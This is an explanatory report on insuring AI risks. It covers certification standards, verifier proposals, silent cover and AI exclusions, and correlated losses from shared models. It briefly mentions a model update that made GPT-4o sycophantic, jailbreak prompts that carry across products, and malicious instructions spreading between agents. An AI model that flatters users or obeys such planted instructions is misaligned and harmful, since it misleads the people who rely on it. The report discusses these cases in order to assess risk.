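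The AIUC-1 standard is weakest on the most serious risks. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists a requirement to "implement or document" guardrails against catastrophic misuse. Zeltser warns that paperwork alone can satisfy some requirements of this kind.

AIUC also has ties to Anthropic, one of the largest developers. Its chief executive, Rune Kvist, used to work there, and Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann invested in AIUC. These ties matter little while AIUC certifies only applications, but they would matter much more if it began to certify Anthropic's models.

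### Monitoring through the developer

Trout and colleagues expect AI insurers to begin with frequent audits and later get much of their information automatically from cloud companies and model developers. A developer can see which model a business uses, whether the business has switched off content filters, how many requests the filters block, and which actions its agents take. An insurer with these data could notice that a bank's agent had started to give investment advice, although the policy was priced for an agent that answers questions about account balances.

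This would be an excellent check on the bank, which couldn't hide the change, but a poor one on the developer, which supplies all the data. If the developer's filter stopped recognising dangerous requests, it would block fewer of them, and the insurer might wrongly conclude that the risk had fallen.

### Pooled claims data

Claims data come from insurers' own files, so the data depend less on what developers choose to disclose. Trout and colleagues' best example is American anaesthesia. After premiums rose in the 1970s, malpractice insurers and the anaesthetists' professional society began to study confidential claims files together and publish better practices. Insurers cut premiums by 15% to 25% for doctors who adopted them. Deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s. The project was probably a major cause, though it's hard to separate its effect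 from that of other improvements in medicine.

American insurers can legally pool claims data, but each hopes its own records will give it an advantage. Cyber insurers did not set up their joint data company, CyberAcuView, until 2021. Trout and colleagues argue that AI insurers have less reason to hoard data, because the data will be outdated within months. Data that becomes outdated so quickly also makes a shared database less useful.

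Until there are more claims, insurers can use public reports. AIUC combined several sources into an index and found that AI incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025, while use of AI grew about 350% a year. Incidents per unit of use therefore fell by about 80%:

1 − (2 ÷ 4.5)² ≈ 0.80

Trout and colleagues warn that the data are noisy and mix very different kinds of harm. Some of the data also come from developers' disclosures.

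### The eight-part insurance system

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* combines all four kinds of evidence into a larger plan. Under this plan, if an AI agent deleted a client's database, the insurer's *incident response* team would stop the agent and find out what went wrong, and its finding would go into a shared *incident database*. Standards bodies would use the finding to update their *standards*. Insurers would test new applicants for the same fault as part of *risk selection*, adjust their *pricing*, and *monitor* existing customers for signs of the fault. Clear *contracts* would settle in advance whether such a loss was covered. Researchers would use *catastrophe modelling* to estimate the cost if the fault struck thousands of businesses at once.

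The parts depend on each other. For example, an insurer can't investigate a loss properly unless a standard has already required the customer to keep logs. Trout and colleagues therefore want insurers, reinsurers, standards bodies and governments to coordinate.

Many of the 37 authors have a commercial interest in the plan. The title page lists four people from AIUC, four from QBE, which backs Testudo, and three from Aon, a broker that would earn commissions in a larger market. One author works at Anthropic and one at OpenAI. Others are academics or work on AI auditing at the non-profit AVERI. Only Trout's listing as an author implies agreement with the whole report. The insurance experts know the business well, but their commercial interest makes them unlikely to conclude that less insurance is needed.

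Most of the plan is about businesses that build on or use other companies' models. Trout and colleagues see insuring these businesses as a trial for insuring the largest risks from model developers, which they expect to need separate institutions. Even if the plan worked, insurers would at first learn much more about these businesses than about developers.

### Licensed verifiers or insurers

Some scholars and lawmakers would rather have specialist firms check the developers. Governments would set safety goals and license *independent verification organisations* (IVOs), which would compete to certify that developers met those goals. Gillian Hadfield calls a version of this "regulatory markets", and the non-profit Fathom has drafted model legislation. Supporters argue that these firms would understand AI better than legislators do and could update their standards faster. They could also examine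 what the public can't see, which would narrow the information gap for insurers too.

The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest AI developers to hire licensed independent verification organizations (IVOs) that report to federal overseers. Connecticut has passed a law creating a pilot program with up to five IVOs, whose certificates would help companies in court without fully protecting them from liability. A failed California bill, SB 813, would have gone further and shielded certified developers from lawsuits.

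Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, objects that developers would choose the most lenient verifiers. The government could revoke a lenient firm's licence, but second-guessing the firm's judgements would take the expertise that the government lacks and IVOs are supposed to provide. Weil would instead require developers to buy liability insurance. The insurer could hire the same specialists, and it would lose money if they were wrong. Weil and Bri Treece of Fathom, who are on opposite sides of this dispute, both helped write *Underwriting the Agent Economy*.

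Insurance is one remedy for the conflict of interest that Weil rightly identifies. Another is for a government to assign verifiers to developers at random and pay them from a common fund, much as researchers did with pollution auditors in Gujarat. Verifiers would then no longer have to please the developer to get hired again, though they would still have little to lose from a mistake.

Weil's model is the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American car insurers fund to test and rate cars. Its ratings have changed how manufacturers design cars. Trout and colleagues report that the risk of serious injury or death in a rollover was 27% lower in cars from 2010–2016 than in those from 1995–1999, and attribute much of the improvement to the institute's ratings.

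But car insurers mostly sell these policies to drivers, and the institute rates manufacturers, so insurers don't lose a customer if a bad rating annoys a manufacturer. Under Weil's proposal, the insurer would judge the developer that pays its premium. A closer equivalent would be a joint laboratory that rates developers' models and is funded by the insurers of many deployers. Insurers could then charge deployers less for using the safer models, though the laboratory could not test unreleased ones without the developer's help.

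### Would competing insurers be stricter?

A developer could shop around for a lenient insurer, just as it could for a lenient verifier. Weil expects lenient insurers to fare badly in competition, because those that charge too little will lose money on claims. Whether they do depends partly on the cost of testing and the size of the policy.

Suppose half of all applicants are careful, with a 2% chance each year of a claim for the full limit, and half are careless, with a 6% chance. A thorough test costs $300,000 and reveals which is which. A lenient insurer skips the test and charges everyone the average expected loss, 4% of the limit.

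| Limit | Lenient insurer's price | Strict insurer's price for a careful applicant |
|---|---|---|
| $5 million | $200,000 | $400,000 |
| $25 million | $1,000,000 | $800,000 |

Careful applicants are better off with the strict insurer only if the coverage limit is above $15 million. With a $25 million limit, they choose the strict insurer, and the lenient one is left with careless customers, who each pay $1 million and cost it $1.5 million on average. With a $5 million limit, even careful applicants prefer the lenient insurer, so nobody pays for the test. AIUC and Armilla advertise limits above $15 million, but Testudo's is lower.

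Even with a high limit, leniency can look profitable for years. An insurer with one careless customer has a 73% chance of getting through five years without a claim. There are only a few leading developers, so an insurer might never insure enough of them to discover its mistake.

Trout and colleagues concede that strong competition to sell cover can make it harder for insurers to insist on precautions, and that customers then suffer more losses. Trout and colleagues want reinsurers and supervisors to impose minimum requirements, which suggests that they don't expect competition alone to keep standards high enough.

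As ransomware attacks surged, the gap in loss ratios between the five best and five worst performers among the 20 largest American cyber insurance groups grew from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020. Trout and colleagues take this as evidence that choosing customers carefully and helping to control their losses benefits insurers. But five groups is a small sample, and some may simply have had riskier customers. If Trout and colleagues are right, carelessness did hurt insurers financially, but only after the attacks had happened.

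Weil admits that insurers would also have little reason to be strict about extreme catastrophes, since they cannot lose more than they can pay. For these risks, an insurer would have no more at stake than a paid auditor. He therefore wants insurers to disclose their risk assessments and be liable for false ones.

### Evaluators whom the developer lets in

An evaluator such as METR has the skill to judge a model, but its information and power depend on the developer's goodwill. As long as access is voluntary, the developer decides which version of a model the evaluator can test, for how long, and with which safeguards on. The evaluator also pays nothing if the developer suffers a huge loss.

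An insurer could strengthen the evaluator's position by hiring it and making access a condition of the policy, so that a developer would lose its cover if it shut the evaluator out. This works only if the developer needs the cover. The insurer and evaluator should also be independent enough to disagree. AIUC's co-founder Rajiv Dattani sits on METR's board and used to be METR's chief operating officer, according to his article with Trout and Kvist.

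Under the legislation that Amodei proposed in November 2026, outside evaluators would work inside AI companies. Depending on how much access the law gave them, they could study models before release and during internal use. They could also read original records instead of summaries, and might notice within days that somebody had switched off a safeguard. An insurer could learn little of this by testing the public product.

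The proposal gives insurers no role, so an insurer would have no automatic right to see the evaluators' findings. Nor could it learn from those findings how often a failure leads to a claim or what a court would award. And the evaluators wouldn't share the insurer's losses, so they might not study the failures most likely to cost it money.

An insurer could get some of the evaluators' findings through its contract with the developer. The developer's legal duty of disclosure might already cover some of them, depending on which law governs the policy, but it would be safest to require the developer to hand over every report the evaluators write, including any written after the policy begins. The insurer should also find out who appoints the evaluators, who can dismiss them, and whether the developer can edit their reports.

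## Silent cover and exclusions, from cyberattacks to AI

An insurer asks for evaluators' reports only about risks it knows it covers, and insurers sometimes cover risks without realizing it. An "all risks" property policy covers damage from any cause that it does not exclude. A general liability policy covers most injuries that a business's products cause, whatever made the products fail. When a new kind of loss appears, these policies cover it even though the premium includes nothing for it. Insurers call this silent cover.

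Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 factories against all risks and charges each one $10,000 a year, a price based on decades of losses from fires and storms. Then a computer virus stops the machines at 100 factories, costing each factory $500,000. The insurer owes $50 million, or five years of premiums from all 1,000 customers. It had a good financial reason to ask about the factories' computer security, but nobody there had realised this.

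### NotPetya and the old war exclusions

On June 27, 2017, malware called NotPetya spread through the computers of Merck, an American drug maker. Attackers had broken into a Ukrainian software company and tampered with updates to its accounting program, which firms in Ukraine used to send tax data to the government. Merck's server in Ukraine downloaded the updates automatically. According to the appeal ruling in *Merck & Co., Inc. v. ACE American Insurance Company* (2023), NotPetya infected about 10,000 of Merck's machines within 90 seconds and more than 40,000 in the end. It displayed a ransom demand, but it left the machines unusable.

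NotPetya reached at least 64 countries, including Russia, where it hit the country's largest oil producer. The White House estimated the worldwide damage at more than $10 billion. In February 2018 the American and British governments blamed the Russian military for the attack, but Russia denied responsibility.

Merck put its losses at more than $1.4 billion, according to Simpson Thacher's *War Exclusion Does Not Bar Coverage For Malware Claims* (2022). The company had 26 all-risks property policies, with $1.75 billion of cover above a $150 million deductible. The policies expressly covered corrupted data and software, but left unclear whether they covered malware that a foreign government had released.

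The insurers refused to pay, citing an exclusion for "hostile or warlike action in time of peace or war" by a government, its armed forces or its agents. Their consultants at the security firm Kroll had concluded that people working for Russia were very likely behind the attack.

Mondelez, the maker of Oreo biscuits, had a similar dispute with Zurich. The company said it had lost 1,700 servers and 24,000 laptops, and claimed more than $100 million under a property policy that covered damage from malicious code. Zurich cited a nearly identical war exclusion. Mondelez sued in Illinois in 2018, and the companies settled in 2022 on undisclosed terms, before any court had decided what the exclusion meant.

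In Merck's case, a New Jersey trial judge ruled in December 2021 that the exclusion applied only to traditional warfare. The judge observed that insurers had known for years that governments carried out cyberattacks but "did nothing to change the language".

Eight insurers appealed, arguing that "hostile" covers any government action that shows ill will or a desire to harm. In May 2023 the appeals court disagreed and held that the exclusion requires military action. It compared the case with older ones. When a military flare drifted onto a milk plant near Saigon during the Vietnam War and burned it, the insurer did not have to pay. But insurers did have to pay for a Pan Am airliner that hijackers blew up, because the hijacking was not an act of war. The court saw NotPetya, an attack on a civilian supplier of accounting software and its civilian customers, as wholly outside any armed conflict.

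Kennedys' *What is Hostile or Warlike?* calls the trial ruling wrong, partly because the exclusion doesn't contain the word "traditional". That is true, but the appeals court reached the same result without relying on that word. The insurers' reading would also have let them refuse claims over almost any unfriendly act by a government.

The New Jersey Supreme Court agreed to hear a further appeal, but Merck and the remaining insurers settled on confidential terms in January 2024, shortly before the hearing. No court decided whether Russia was responsible, because it made no difference under the judges' reading of the exclusion.

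### Regulators ask insurers to be clear

The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises insurers' finances, began reviewing silent cover in 2015. Its statement *Cyber insurance underwriting risk* (2017) came out the month after NotPetya. It distinguishes affirmative cyber risk, which a policy names, from non-affirmative or "silent" risk, which a policy neither names nor excludes. The PRA expected insurers to find their silent risks and reduce any they had not meant to take. They could charge for the cover, exclude it, cap it, or provide it free if the board had checked what it might cost.

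Progress was slow. In a 2018 survey, insurers blamed pressure from brokers and a lack of data, among other things. Intelligent Insurer's *PRA sets out plans for regulating silent cyber in 2019* reports that the PRA told them these problems could be overcome and asked for action plans by mid-2019.

Lloyd's went further that July, requiring every policy sold in its market either to exclude cyber losses or to cover them explicitly, according to Reuters' *Lloyd's of London calls for cyber cover clarity in insurance policies* (2019). The Lloyd's bulletin *Providing clarity for Lloyd's customers on coverage for cyber exposures* (2019) set January 1, 2020 as the start date for property policies.

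Customers could now tell whether their policies covered cyber losses. But insurers could comply with the rule by either covering or excluding these losses, so it did not by itself give anyone a reason to inspect a customer's computers.

### What Lloyd's requires for state-backed attacks

In August 2022 Lloyd's turned to policies that expressly cover cyberattacks. It worried that a government might use a cyberattack to disrupt a whole country, which would harm many policyholders at once. From March 31, 2023, Lloyd's required separate cyber policies sold in its market to exclude certain state-backed attacks unless it agreed otherwise. Clifford Chance's *Lloyd's cyber war exclusion* (2023) notes that this could make these policies inconsistent with those sold elsewhere.

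Lloyd's set five requirements for the exclusion. It must exclude losses from war, unless another clause already does. It must also exclude losses from state-backed cyberattacks that significantly impair a country's ability to function or defend itself. It must state whether it also applies to computers outside that country, set out a robust method for deciding which state was responsible, and define its key terms.

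Insurers wrote many different clauses to meet these requirements, and Lloyd's sorted them into types. The main types are below, based on the Lloyd's bulletin *State backed cyber attack wordings* (2024).

| Type | State-backed attacks that the clause excludes | May Lloyd's insurers use it in 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All of them | Yes |
| 2 | Attacks in a war, and any others that significantly impair a state | Yes |
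| 3 | As type 2, but peacetime losses outside the impaired state stay covered | Yes |
| 4 | As type 3, but wartime losses outside the warring states also stay covered | No |
| 7 | None, or too few to meet the rules | No |

An insurer can still cover cyberattacks in a conventional war, but only through a clear and separate grant of cover.

The Lloyd's Market Association, which represents insurers at Lloyd's, had already published four model clauses. Bradley's *Four New Cyber War Exclusions from Lloyd's Market Association* (2022) compares them. The strictest, *War, Cyber War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 1*, excludes all losses from war or from a "cyber operation", roughly an attack on computers by or on behalf of a state. The most generous, *War, Cyber War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 4*, excludes losses from war, from retaliation between certain powerful states, and from attacks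 that do major damage to a country's essential services or security. It still covers "bystanding" computers affected by this last kind of attack. Munich Re's clause, *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion* (2023), makes a similar exception for computers outside the impaired country.

Under Exclusion No. 1, the insurers would have owed Merck nothing if they could prove that Russia was responsible for NotPetya. Under Munich Re's clause, Merck could have argued that the attack had impaired Ukraine in peacetime. If that argument had succeeded, Merck would have lost only the claim for its Ukrainian computers. But Russia and Ukraine had been in armed conflict since 2014, and Munich Re's exception does not apply to attacks that are part of a war. If a court had found that NotPetya was part of that war, Merck would have received nothing for its American factories either.

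### Proving which state attacked

The insurer has to prove that an exclusion applies, so it has to show who was behind the attack. Under the original Exclusion No. 1, the main evidence is whether the government of the country where the damaged computers are blames another state.

This test is convenient but poor. A multinational company has computers in many countries, and their governments may disagree about who was responsible for an attack. A government may keep quiet to protect its spies or avoid a confrontation, or it may be too quick to blame an enemy. Governments may also take a long time to assign blame, and the original clause lets the insurer withhold payment while it waits for an official view. The United States and Britain took almost eight months to blame Russia for NotPetya.

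Under the association's later revision of the clause, *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 1*, the two sides consider whatever "objectively reasonable evidence" they have, which may include an official statement. The revised approach depends less on politics but gives them more to argue about.

Governments often act through criminal gangs or other outsiders, and Simmons & Simmons' *State sponsored cyber-attacks and insurance* warns that it can be hard to confirm that a group works for a state. It also warns that nobody has yet tested in court how long a country must be impaired before an exclusion applies.

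The outcome is also all or nothing. In an ordinary civil case, the insurer has to show that state involvement is more likely than not. An insurer facing a $1.4 billion claim would therefore owe nothing if the evidence made state involvement 55% likely, and the full amount if the evidence made it 45% likely. Because a small difference in the evidence can decide the whole claim, both sides have a strong reason to settle, and a settlement leaves later policyholders without a ruling to rely on.

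### Verisk's three forms and Berkley's "absolute" exclusion

Insurance for AI risks has followed a similar path from silent cover to exclusions. General liability policies covered many AI risks, but the broker Lockton Re, quoted by CSIS, found in February 2026 that general liability insurers "do not currently model, underwrite, or price AI risks".

In January 2026, Verisk released three optional exclusions for generative AI. Its ISO unit drafts the standard forms that most American general liability insurers build on, and insurers can add any of the three exclusions to a policy. *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, by the insurance agents' association Big "I", describes the coverage they remove.

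| Form | Injury and property damage | Advertising and personal injury, such as libel |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Removed | Removed |
| CG 40 48 | Still covered | Removed |
| CG 35 08, for policies on products and finished work | Removed | Not part of this cover |

All three exclusions apply to losses "arising out of" generative AI, which they define as a "machine-based learning system or model that is trained on data" and can create content or responses. The definition lists text, images, audio, video and code only as examples of such content.

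A chatbot clearly fits this definition, but other systems are harder to classify. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) illustrates insurers' fear of repeated errors with a faulty AI vision system that passes thousands of defective products on a production line. A system that only accepts or rejects each item does not obviously create content, and a court would have to decide whether "accept" counts as a response. The exclusion might therefore miss one of the losses that worry insurers.

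The insurer W.R. Berkley wrote a much broader exclusion for directors' and officers', professional and fiduciary liability policies. Policyholder Pulse's *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies*, by lawyers who represent policyholders, describes it. Berkley defines AI as any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. This definition would probably include credit scoring and spam filters that businesses have used for years.

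Berkley's exclusion also applies to AI that somebody else used, and to a business's failure to notice that material from outsiders was made with AI. It removes cover for claims over a company's statements about AI, breaches of AI laws, and official demands to investigate AI risks. Because the exclusion covers "actual or alleged use", CSIS points out, a plaintiff only has to assert that AI was involved, however weakly, for the insurer to invoke it.

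Berkley's wording would remove cover for almost every lawsuit that an AI developer's directors are likely to face. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce an exclusion that leaves the customer with little of the cover they paid for, and Policyholder Pulse expects this argument to be strongest for companies whose main business is AI. But no court has yet ruled on it, and a developer that knowingly signed a policy with such a prominent exclusion might find it hard to claim surprise.

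### How many policies exclude AI?

American insurers usually have to file a new form with each state before they can use it there. They may then add it to every policy, only to those of a few risky customers, or to none. Counts of filings, approvals and policies that include the form therefore measure different things.

*The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that the insurance marketplace Trades Coverage counted 4,078 state filing records for generative AI exclusions by July 31, 2026, up from zero in the middle of 2025. Of these, 2,369 were in force. The count does not measure how many policies exclude AI. An insurer that files one form in 40 states can create 40 records without excluding AI for a single customer, while one record could affect thousands of businesses. The headline of a later article by Rosanes, *ISO's generative AI exclusion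 is already on thousands of CGL policies* (2026), refers to policies but is based on the same count of records.

Regulators have rarely objected. The Information, a technology news site, found that states had approved more than 80% of requests from subsidiaries of large insurers, as CSIS reports. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* adds that Florida, Connecticut and Maryland approved the most.

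Big "I"'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* (2026) reports a finding by the data company Insuraviews that regulators had approved just over 41% of AI exclusions filed by late April and rejected less than 1%. Most of the rest were probably still pending, or were in states where an insurer can go ahead unless the regulator objects in time. Regulators approved about 98% of the filings they had decided. They typically rejected exclusions because the wording was too broad, lacked a proper definition of generative AI, freed the insurer from defending lawsuits, or conflicted with a state AI law.

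Nobody seems to know how many policies contain these exclusions. Joe Lam, who helped write Verisk's forms, could not say how many insurers were using them in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). AIG won permission for an exclusion but told CSIS's sources that it had no current plans to use it. According to *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks*, the broker Gallagher says that exclusions have begun to appear in general liability policies but gives no number. A founder of Testudo predicted in 2025 that 95% of insurers would adopt Verisk's exclusions immediately, but Testudo sells cover to businesses that lose theirs, so it had a reason to expect wide adoption.

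Competition may discourage insurers from adopting broad AI exclusions. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who spoke to Insurance Journal, expects insurers to adopt some kind of AI exclusion quickly, but says a broad one makes a policy harder to sell when every customer uses AI. John Doyle, the head of the broker Marsh, warned of "real confusion and uncertainty" from broad exclusions (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). If large brokers steer customers away from such policies, many of the filed exclusion forms may stay unused.

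CSIS also relies on a table, adapted from work by Aon, that compares 14 AI risks with eight lines of insurance. The table marks 90 of its 112 combinations "excluded", which CSIS treats as evidence that insurers are retreating. That count is weaker evidence than it looks, because a business needs only one line to cover each risk. If exactly one line covered each risk, the table would show 98 exclusions but no gap in cover. Some risks in the table are not covered by any line, which is better evidence of a gap.

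### One accident and the words "arising out of"

Suppose a company installs a storage rack in a customer's warehouse, and the rack collapses and injures one of the customer's employees, who wins $2 million in damages. The company used a generative AI tool somewhere in the job, and its general liability policy has CG 40 47 attached. Whether the policy covers the damages depends on what the tool did and how strong a link a court requires between the tool and the injury.

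| What the AI tool did | If AI must be the main cause | If AI need only contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Calculated the wrong weight limit, which nobody checked | Insurer refuses | Insurer refuses |
| Calculated the wrong limit, which an engineer then approved | Unclear | Insurer refuses |
| Reviewed an earlier accident and overlooked the weak part | Insurer probably pays | Unclear |
| Calculated the wrong limit, but missing bolts would have brought the rack down anyway | Insurer probably pays | Unclear |
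| Wrote the price quotation, which had no effect on the rack | Insurer pays | Insurer pays |

Rosanes describes a case like the one in the third row, in which an employer uses AI to investigate accidents and a worker is later hurt. The insurer could argue that a better investigation would have removed the danger, even though the AI did not create it.

American courts often read "arising out of" as requiring only a loose link. The Merck ruling cites two New Jersey cases that should worry the rack company. In one, the state's highest court applied an exclusion for claims "arising out of and in the course of employment" to a claim over a dismissal. In the other, an insurer had excluded anything "in any way connected with" its policyholder's work in certain New York counties. It did not have to pay when a Home Depot employee there was hurt by a blind-cutting machine the policyholder had supplied.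 Merck won because its insurers needed to stretch the word "hostile", but the rack company's insurer would not need to stretch the wording of its exclusion if the company's AI tool had miscalculated the weight limit.

Policyholders still have arguments for coverage. Jones Day's *"A-Eye" on Coverage* stresses that courts read exclusions narrowly and resolve unclear wording in the policyholder's favour. Policyholder Pulse adds that courts have rejected exclusions where the injury could have happened without the excluded conduct, as with the missing bolts. An insurer must also usually defend a whole lawsuit if the policy might cover any part of it. If the injured worker blames both the AI tool and careless installation, the insurer may have to pay the company's lawyers even if it owes none of the damages.

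Berkley's wording would change the last row of the table. If the injured worker's lawyer alleged that AI designed the rack, when it only wrote the quotation, an insurer with Berkley's exclusion could refuse the claim because of the allegation alone. Berkley's form is not meant for accidents like this one, but a professional claim over a bad design could raise the same problem.

The exclusion also discourages companies from recording when they use AI. The insurer has to prove that AI contributed to the loss, and it will look for the proof in the company's records, so a company that keeps no such records is more likely to get paid than one that logs everything. Engineers and other insurers would need those logs to prevent the next collapse.

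### Blaming a state and blaming a model

Insurers will face some of the same difficulties with AI that they faced with state-backed cyberattacks, because other people hold the evidence. The best evidence about a cyberattack may be in an intelligence agency's files, while for AI it is in the records of the business that used the model and the developer that trained it.

The disputes differ in other ways. The NotPetya dispute was over who had sent the malware and why, since everyone agreed that it had caused the damage. After the rack collapse, everyone may agree that the company used a particular model, but they will dispute how much that mattered, because the engineer, the installer and the company that built the tool around the model may all have contributed.

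Investigators can sometimes give a model the same request again to see whether it repeats its mistake, which they cannot do with a cyberattack. But models often give different answers to the same question, and the developer may have replaced the model by the time anyone investigates. If the model gives the wrong weight limit in three out of 100 repeats, it could have made the original error, but the test doesn't prove that it did.

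AI losses also have no equivalent of a government statement that names the attacker. Courts and insurers could ask the developer, but the developer would have a reason to blame the user. If an AI policy depends on whether a model caused a loss, it would be sensible for the contract to name a neutral investigator in advance and require logs that the investigator can use.

If a gang uses an AI model to write malware and the victim's policy has an AI exclusion, the insurer might have to establish who attacked, whether they used a model, and whether the attack would have worked without it. The victim has no records that could show either of the last two. Fenwick's *The End of 'Silent AI'?* says some cyber insurers have avoided this dispute by confirming that they cover attacks carried out with AI.

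### Do exclusions lead to cover with conditions?

Supporters of exclusions can point to cyber insurance. Insurers removed cyber losses from ordinary policies and sold separate cover, and eventually required buyers of that cover to use multi-factor authentication. Lyons expects AI to follow the same pattern but faster. In an older precedent, Lloyd's insurers began to exclude war losses from shipping policies in the eighteenth century, and shipowners can now buy that cover separately.

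There are early signs of this with AI. CSIS reports that the insurer CFC wrote explicit AI cover into seven of its products in June 2026. Presenters from Insuraviews expect exclusions to split into two kinds. One would remove cover for all AI losses, and the other would keep cover for AI use that a business discloses and can show to an auditor. The second kind would give businesses a reason to keep good records, whereas CG 40 47 discourages them from doing so.

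When ISO excluded cyber risks from general liability, insurers were already selling separate cyber policies. Rosanes reports that in August 2026, insurers whose forms the states approve offered no comparable replacement for AI. Specialist insurers outside that system do sell AI cover, but with low limits.

Separate cover doesn't always come with conditions, either. Testudo designed its product for businesses that lose AI cover under Verisk's exclusions, and Big "I" reported before the launch that it would involve no invasive audits. If many customers choose this kind of cover, insurers will be charging for a risk that policies used to cover silently, but they won't be doing much to reduce it.

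Whether an insurer gains from testing AI tools can depend on how many customers buy AI cover. Suppose an insurer has 500 customers whose ordinary policies silently cover AI, with expected AI losses of $2,000 each a year. For $300,000 a year, the insurer could test the AI tools these customers use and get the worst faults fixed, which would halve the losses. This would save it $500,000, so testing would be worthwhile, but the insurer doesn't know about the losses. If it excludes AI, testing saves it nothing. If it then sells separate AI cover, testing saves it $1,000 for each customer who buys, so more than 300 of the 500 would have to buy for the savings to exceed the cost.

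When fewer businesses buy cover, the exclusion leaves the uninsured ones to bear their own losses. Victims may go unpaid, and no insurer has enough at stake to do its own testing. CSIS calls this "regulating by withdrawal", and Baker and Swedloff found the same problem with gun insurance.

An exclusion could still make some businesses more careful, because they would have to pay for AI accidents themselves. It might push a few to ask developers for better terms or safer models, though deployers have had little success with such requests so far. That pressure would come from uninsured customers rather than from insurers, who would no longer need to know which model was safer.

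Developers could face their own gap in cover. Big "I" reports that Testudo would not at first cover companies that develop generative AI, because their technology and professional policies already did. But Berkley wrote its absolute exclusion for professional policies, among others. If other insurers copy it before anyone offers developers affirmative cover, developers will lose their silent cover and have no obvious way to replace it.

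An insurer willing to fill that gap could ask for a lot in return, such as access to unpublished tests, though the richest developers might still prefer a captive, which is an insurer they own.

Silent cover will also take years to disappear. Many general liability policies pay for injuries that happened while the policy was in force, even if the victim sues much later. Someone hurt by an AI product in 2024 might sue in 2028, and the company that sold it might still be covered by its 2024 policy, which had no AI exclusion. Policyholder Pulse points out that the new exclusions may even help such a claim, because a court could ask why insurers needed them if the old policies never covered AI.

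## Correlated losses from shared AI models

Silent cover is most dangerous to an insurer when many old policies can produce claims at once, which could happen if customers in different industries rely on the same AI model. Insurance works best when losses are independent, meaning that one customer's loss doesn't make another's more likely. A company that insures houses all over the country against fire can predict fairly well how many will burn, though not which ones. If the houses are all on one street, a single fire could destroy most of them.

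### What a small correlation costs

Correlation, written ρ, measures how closely two customers' losses go together. It is 0 if the losses are independent and 1 if they always happen in the same year. Suppose n customers have equal risks, σ² is the variance of one customer's yearly losses, and every pair of customers has the same correlation. Then:

variance of total losses = nσ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ]

The square root of the variance is the standard deviation, which shows roughly how far total losses tend to be from their average.

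Take an insurer with 1,000 policies, each with a 1% chance every year of a $10 million loss.

| Correlation | Expected losses per year | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | $31 million |
| 0.05 | $100 million | $225 million |
| 1 | $100 million | $995 million |

With a correlation of 1, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other.

Selling more policies makes an insurer's total losses much more predictable only if losses are independent. In that case, growing from 1,000 policies to 10,000 cuts the standard deviation of total losses from 31% of expected losses to 10%. If the losses on any two policies have a correlation of 0.05, the same growth cuts it only from 225% to 223%.

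Even a correlation of 0.05 between customers' losses can be dangerous for an insurer. It can arise, for example, when all 1,000 customers use the same AI model, which has a 1% chance of failing badly each year. About eight customers have a loss in a normal year, but about 231 do in a year when the model fails, and the insurer then owes $2.3 billion.

To survive all but the worst year in 200, this insurer must be able to pay $2.3 billion, compared with about $190 million if losses were independent. If investors want a 10% return on the capital needed beyond expected losses, the price of each policy before expenses rises from about $109,000 to $321,000. The average harm is the same in both cases, so many customers would probably refuse to pay the higher price.

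### How one failure reaches many customers

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply the models behind more than 80% of business deployments, according to Trout and colleagues. Three cloud companies provide about 60% of the computing services that AI agents run on.

A faulty update is the simplest way for one failure to reach many customers. In 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o more flattering, then reversed it a week later after users complained that the model was sycophantic and could reinforce people's delusions. A similar change to a model behind thousands of products could alter all of them at once.

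Products built on the same model share its weaknesses, so a prompt that gets past the model's safeguards may work on many of them. Researchers have demonstrated malicious instructions that spread from one AI agent to another, although Trout and colleagues know of no major loss from such an attack.

An outage or withdrawal of a shared AI model can stop many businesses at once. In June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 after it had been available for three days, according to Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum in *AI Catastrophe Risk*. The model returned on July 1 with new safeguards.

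When many chatbots give the same wrong advice, the shared error can be hard to notice. If 300 pharmacies use chatbots built on a model that wrongly treats two drugs as safe to take together, the chatbots might repeat the mistake for months. The claims would arrive slowly, and if the chatbots had different brand names, insurers might not realise that the claims had the same cause.

Losses can also be correlated without any technical failure. One court ruling could make thousands of businesses liable for AI mistakes they previously didn't have to pay for. Trout and colleagues say unexpected changes in the law helped bring American liability insurance close to collapse in the 1980s.

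Using several developers should help. If the 1,000 customers split evenly between three models that fail independently, each failure hits only a third of them, and the standard deviation falls from $225 million to about $132 million. Trout and colleagues report that most companies that build AI applications already keep a backup model from another developer. A backup is useful in an outage, but it takes over only when a person or system detects the failure, so it may not help when a model gives bad advice.

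Different developers' models may also fail together. In *Switching AI providers does not make clients' risks independent*, Rosanes (2026) reports this warning from research by the insurer Zurich and the University of St. Gallen. Some attacks work on many companies' models, and agents built on different models often connect to other software through the same protocol. An insurer that treats three developers as independent risks will therefore hold too little capital.

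### One huge claim or many moderate ones

Victims of a failure might sue the developer, its customers or both. Insurers can handle one large claim against a developer more easily than many smaller claims against its customers, because the policy limit caps what they pay. If a developer with $300 million of cover owes $3 billion, its insurers pay $300 million and the developer owes the rest. But if the same failure costs 1,000 of its customers $3 million each, and each has a $5 million limit, their insurers owe nearly all of the $3 billion.

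Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon makes the same distinction in Tom's Hardware's *Insurers move to limit AI liability as multi billion dollar risks emerge*. He says the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from an error by one company's AI agent, but not a failure further up the supply chain that causes a thousand losses at once.

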